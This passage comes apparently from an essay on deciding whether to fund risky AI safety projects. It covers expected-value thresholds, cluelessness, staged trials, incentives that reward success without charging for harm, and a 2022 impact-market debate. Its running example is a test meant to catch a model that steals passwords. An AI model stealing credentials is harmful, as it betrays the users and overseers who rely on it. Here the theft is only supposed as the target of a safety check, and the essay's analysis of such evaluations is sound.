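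2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason.
3. Their understanding is that coarse, because they can't describe many possible outcomes precisely and haven't thought of others at all.

He concludes that impartial altruism doesn't justify preferring any action to any other. He also rejects the assumption behind the even-noise model that unknown considerations cancel out. A funder who discovers a new way for the password test to backfire should revise their view of what else might be missing, and there is no guarantee that the remaining possibilities still cancel out.

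The best argument for using a range is that it honestly reflects how little anyone knows. This argument needn't undermine ordinary decisions, because DiGiovanni accepts intuitive judgments where people understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. A funder may meet those conditions when judging whether the test will catch a model that steals passwords, but is less likely to meet them when judging whether catching it will make the next thousand years go better.

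*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that the conclusion goes much further than the evidence. It distinguishes between claiming that a question is hard and claiming that nobody could realistically form a reasonable expectation about it, even after careful investigation. The objection seems right for many safety projects. A funder could ask the companies what they would do with a pass, and might narrow the range from 5–30 percent to 5–15 percent, entirely below the threshold. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* suggests a less demanding rule, under which one option can be better than another to some degree without being better at every point in the range.

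A range that includes the threshold is not an argument for declining either. The same post notes that "doing nothing" is also doing something, though with a relatively small direct effect. If the funder declines, the companies may rely on a worse test, or the researchers may take jobs making models more capable. Keeping options open isn't neutral either. In *Quotes*, Holden Karnofsky points out that someone who gives a government a new power doesn't know who will hold office when the government uses it. A funder who can't decide on impartial grounds can still decide for other reasons, such as a promise to the researchers or a rule against exposing people to danger without their consent.

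### Changing the project instead of the rule

The funder can often avoid choosing between these rules by changing the project. Suppose the harm ratio is 4, so the threshold is 20 percent, and the probability of harm is 30 percent. If the project has an effect, its expected value is $0.7B - 0.3 \times 4B = -0.5B$.

Now suppose the group runs the test at one company first. The company keeps its existing monitoring in place, and the group watches what managers do with the results before it approaches anyone else. If this prevents three quarters of the harm and gives up a tenth of the benefit, the new ratio is

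$$r = \frac{4 \times 0.25}{0.9} \approx 1.1$$

and the threshold rises to about 47 percent. The same 30 percent chance of harm is now acceptable, with an expected value of $+0.33B$.

The funder should count the improvement only once. If the trial makes every backfire a quarter as large, it lowers the harm ratio, as above. If instead it turns three out of four backfires into null outcomes, the probability of harm falls to about 10 percent, while the harm ratio rises slightly to 4.4 because the benefit is smaller. The expected value is $+0.33B$ in both cases. A funder who used both the lower probability and the lower ratio would make the project look much safer than it is.

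This kind of caution isn't always worthwhile. With a ratio of 4, the delay loses more than it saves if the probability of harm is below about 3 percent.

Staging works only if the harm appears during the trial, somebody notices it, and that person can still stop. Publication usually doesn't meet these conditions. Once a group puts a method for eliciting dangerous capabilities online, others can copy it within minutes, and the misuse may come years later. Suppose the group publishes half the method first, and this prevents only a twentieth of the harm but loses a tenth of the benefit. The ratio of harm to benefit rises from 4 to 4.2 and the threshold falls to 19 percent, so the staged version is slightly worse than the original.

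Founding a company is hard to reverse because, even if the founders close it, its rivals won't necessarily slow down again and its engineers may take what they learned elsewhere. A law can create a group who depend on it and will fight its repeal. For projects like these, the useful stages come before the irreversible step. A group can show its method to a few trusted reviewers and test a defence against it before publishing it. Publication could still cause harm that the reviewers didn't foresee.

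A trial that finds no harm can also mislead. Managers may behave carefully because they know the researchers are watching, and the harm from false reassurance may take longer to develop than the trial lasts.

### Rewards for success without a charge for harm

This assumes that the person deciding cares about the harm. Someone who gains from success and loses nothing from a backfire will act as if the harm ratio were zero, which makes the break-even probability 100 percent.

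A founder who is rewarded for removing risk but not penalized for adding it will prefer projects with more extreme results. Suppose the founder receives $1 million for every 0.1 point of risk removed and pays nothing for risk added. A project that is sure to remove 0.05 point would earn the founder $500,000. One with an even chance of removing 0.2 point or adding 0.4 would earn an expected $1 million, so the founder will choose it even though it adds 0.1 point of risk on average. Shareholders in an AI company are in a similar position, since they can become very rich if it succeeds but can't lose more than they invested.

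A 2022 debate about markets in charitable impact dealt with this problem. In these markets, investors pay for a charitable project at the start and receive certificates, which a funder later buys as a reward if the project succeeds. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* points out that a disastrous project's certificates are worth zero, the same as those of a project that achieved nothing. Investors may therefore pay a high price for a project that everyone expects to do harm on average. The post describes the danger as especially serious for work on catastrophic risks, where a project may speed up AI or intensify competition between laboratories.

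A commenter explained why betting against bad projects wouldn't correct the price. Suppose a harmful project has a 10 percent chance of ending well, and its certificates would then be worth $1 million. They are worth $100,000 today, no matter how much damage the project would do in the other 90 percent of cases, so anyone who bets on a lower price will lose money on average.

Another commenter proposed that participants put down a deposit, which the funder could destroy if the project did harm. If an investor paid $50,000 for the certificates above, a deposit of about $56,000 would remove the expected profit and so stop this investor, but it would be small compared with a harm as large as the $1 million benefit. Others suggested compulsory insurance, so that insurers would have to estimate the possible damage in advance. This might work for moderate harms, but if a catastrophe killed most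 of an insurer's customers, there might be nobody left to make a claim, and the insurer could not pay for the damage anyway.

The funders who buy certificates could instead refuse to pay more than a project deserved on the evidence available when it began. According to the post, this probably wouldn't be enough. In hindsight, a lucky project would look wiser than it was, and some funders would buy results just because they liked them. Since the price depends on the most generous future buyer, careful funders couldn't do much to lower it. This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that luck in the results matters as well as differences of opinion.

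Denis Drescher and two colleagues, who were building the markets, replied that they had spent most of the nine months to March 2022 thinking about the downsides. They argued that prizes and ordinary financial markets already reward people in this lopsided way, and that anyone with money and a large following can reward whatever they like. They also expected large benefits. A funder who expects one project in ten to succeed would have far fewer projects to assess, and investors from different backgrounds would find good projects the funder would never have heard of. They compared giving up because of the risks to giving up on self-driving cars because someone could tamper with street signs.

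Their point about prizes is correct, but it shows that the problem is widespread, not that a new market would be harmless. The benefits they describe are also real, but are easiest to get from projects that can't do much damage, such as distributing bednets. The critics also worried that the market was itself a risky project, and that its builders might later sell certificates for having created it. They wanted funders to pay for that work only in advance, so that nobody would profit from taking the risk and getting lucky.

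An ordinary grant can create the same incentive. Suppose the researchers running the password trial will receive $1 million if it expands and nothing if they stop. At the end of the trial, they privately think expansion has a 60 percent chance of doing harm four times as large as the benefit, $B$. The expected value of expanding is $-2B$, but they still gain by reporting that all went well. If the funder promises the same payment for a well-documented decision to stop, the researchers have no financial reason to hide what they saw. A lazy team might stop too early, and the funder would lose some benefit, but this wouldn't add to the danger.
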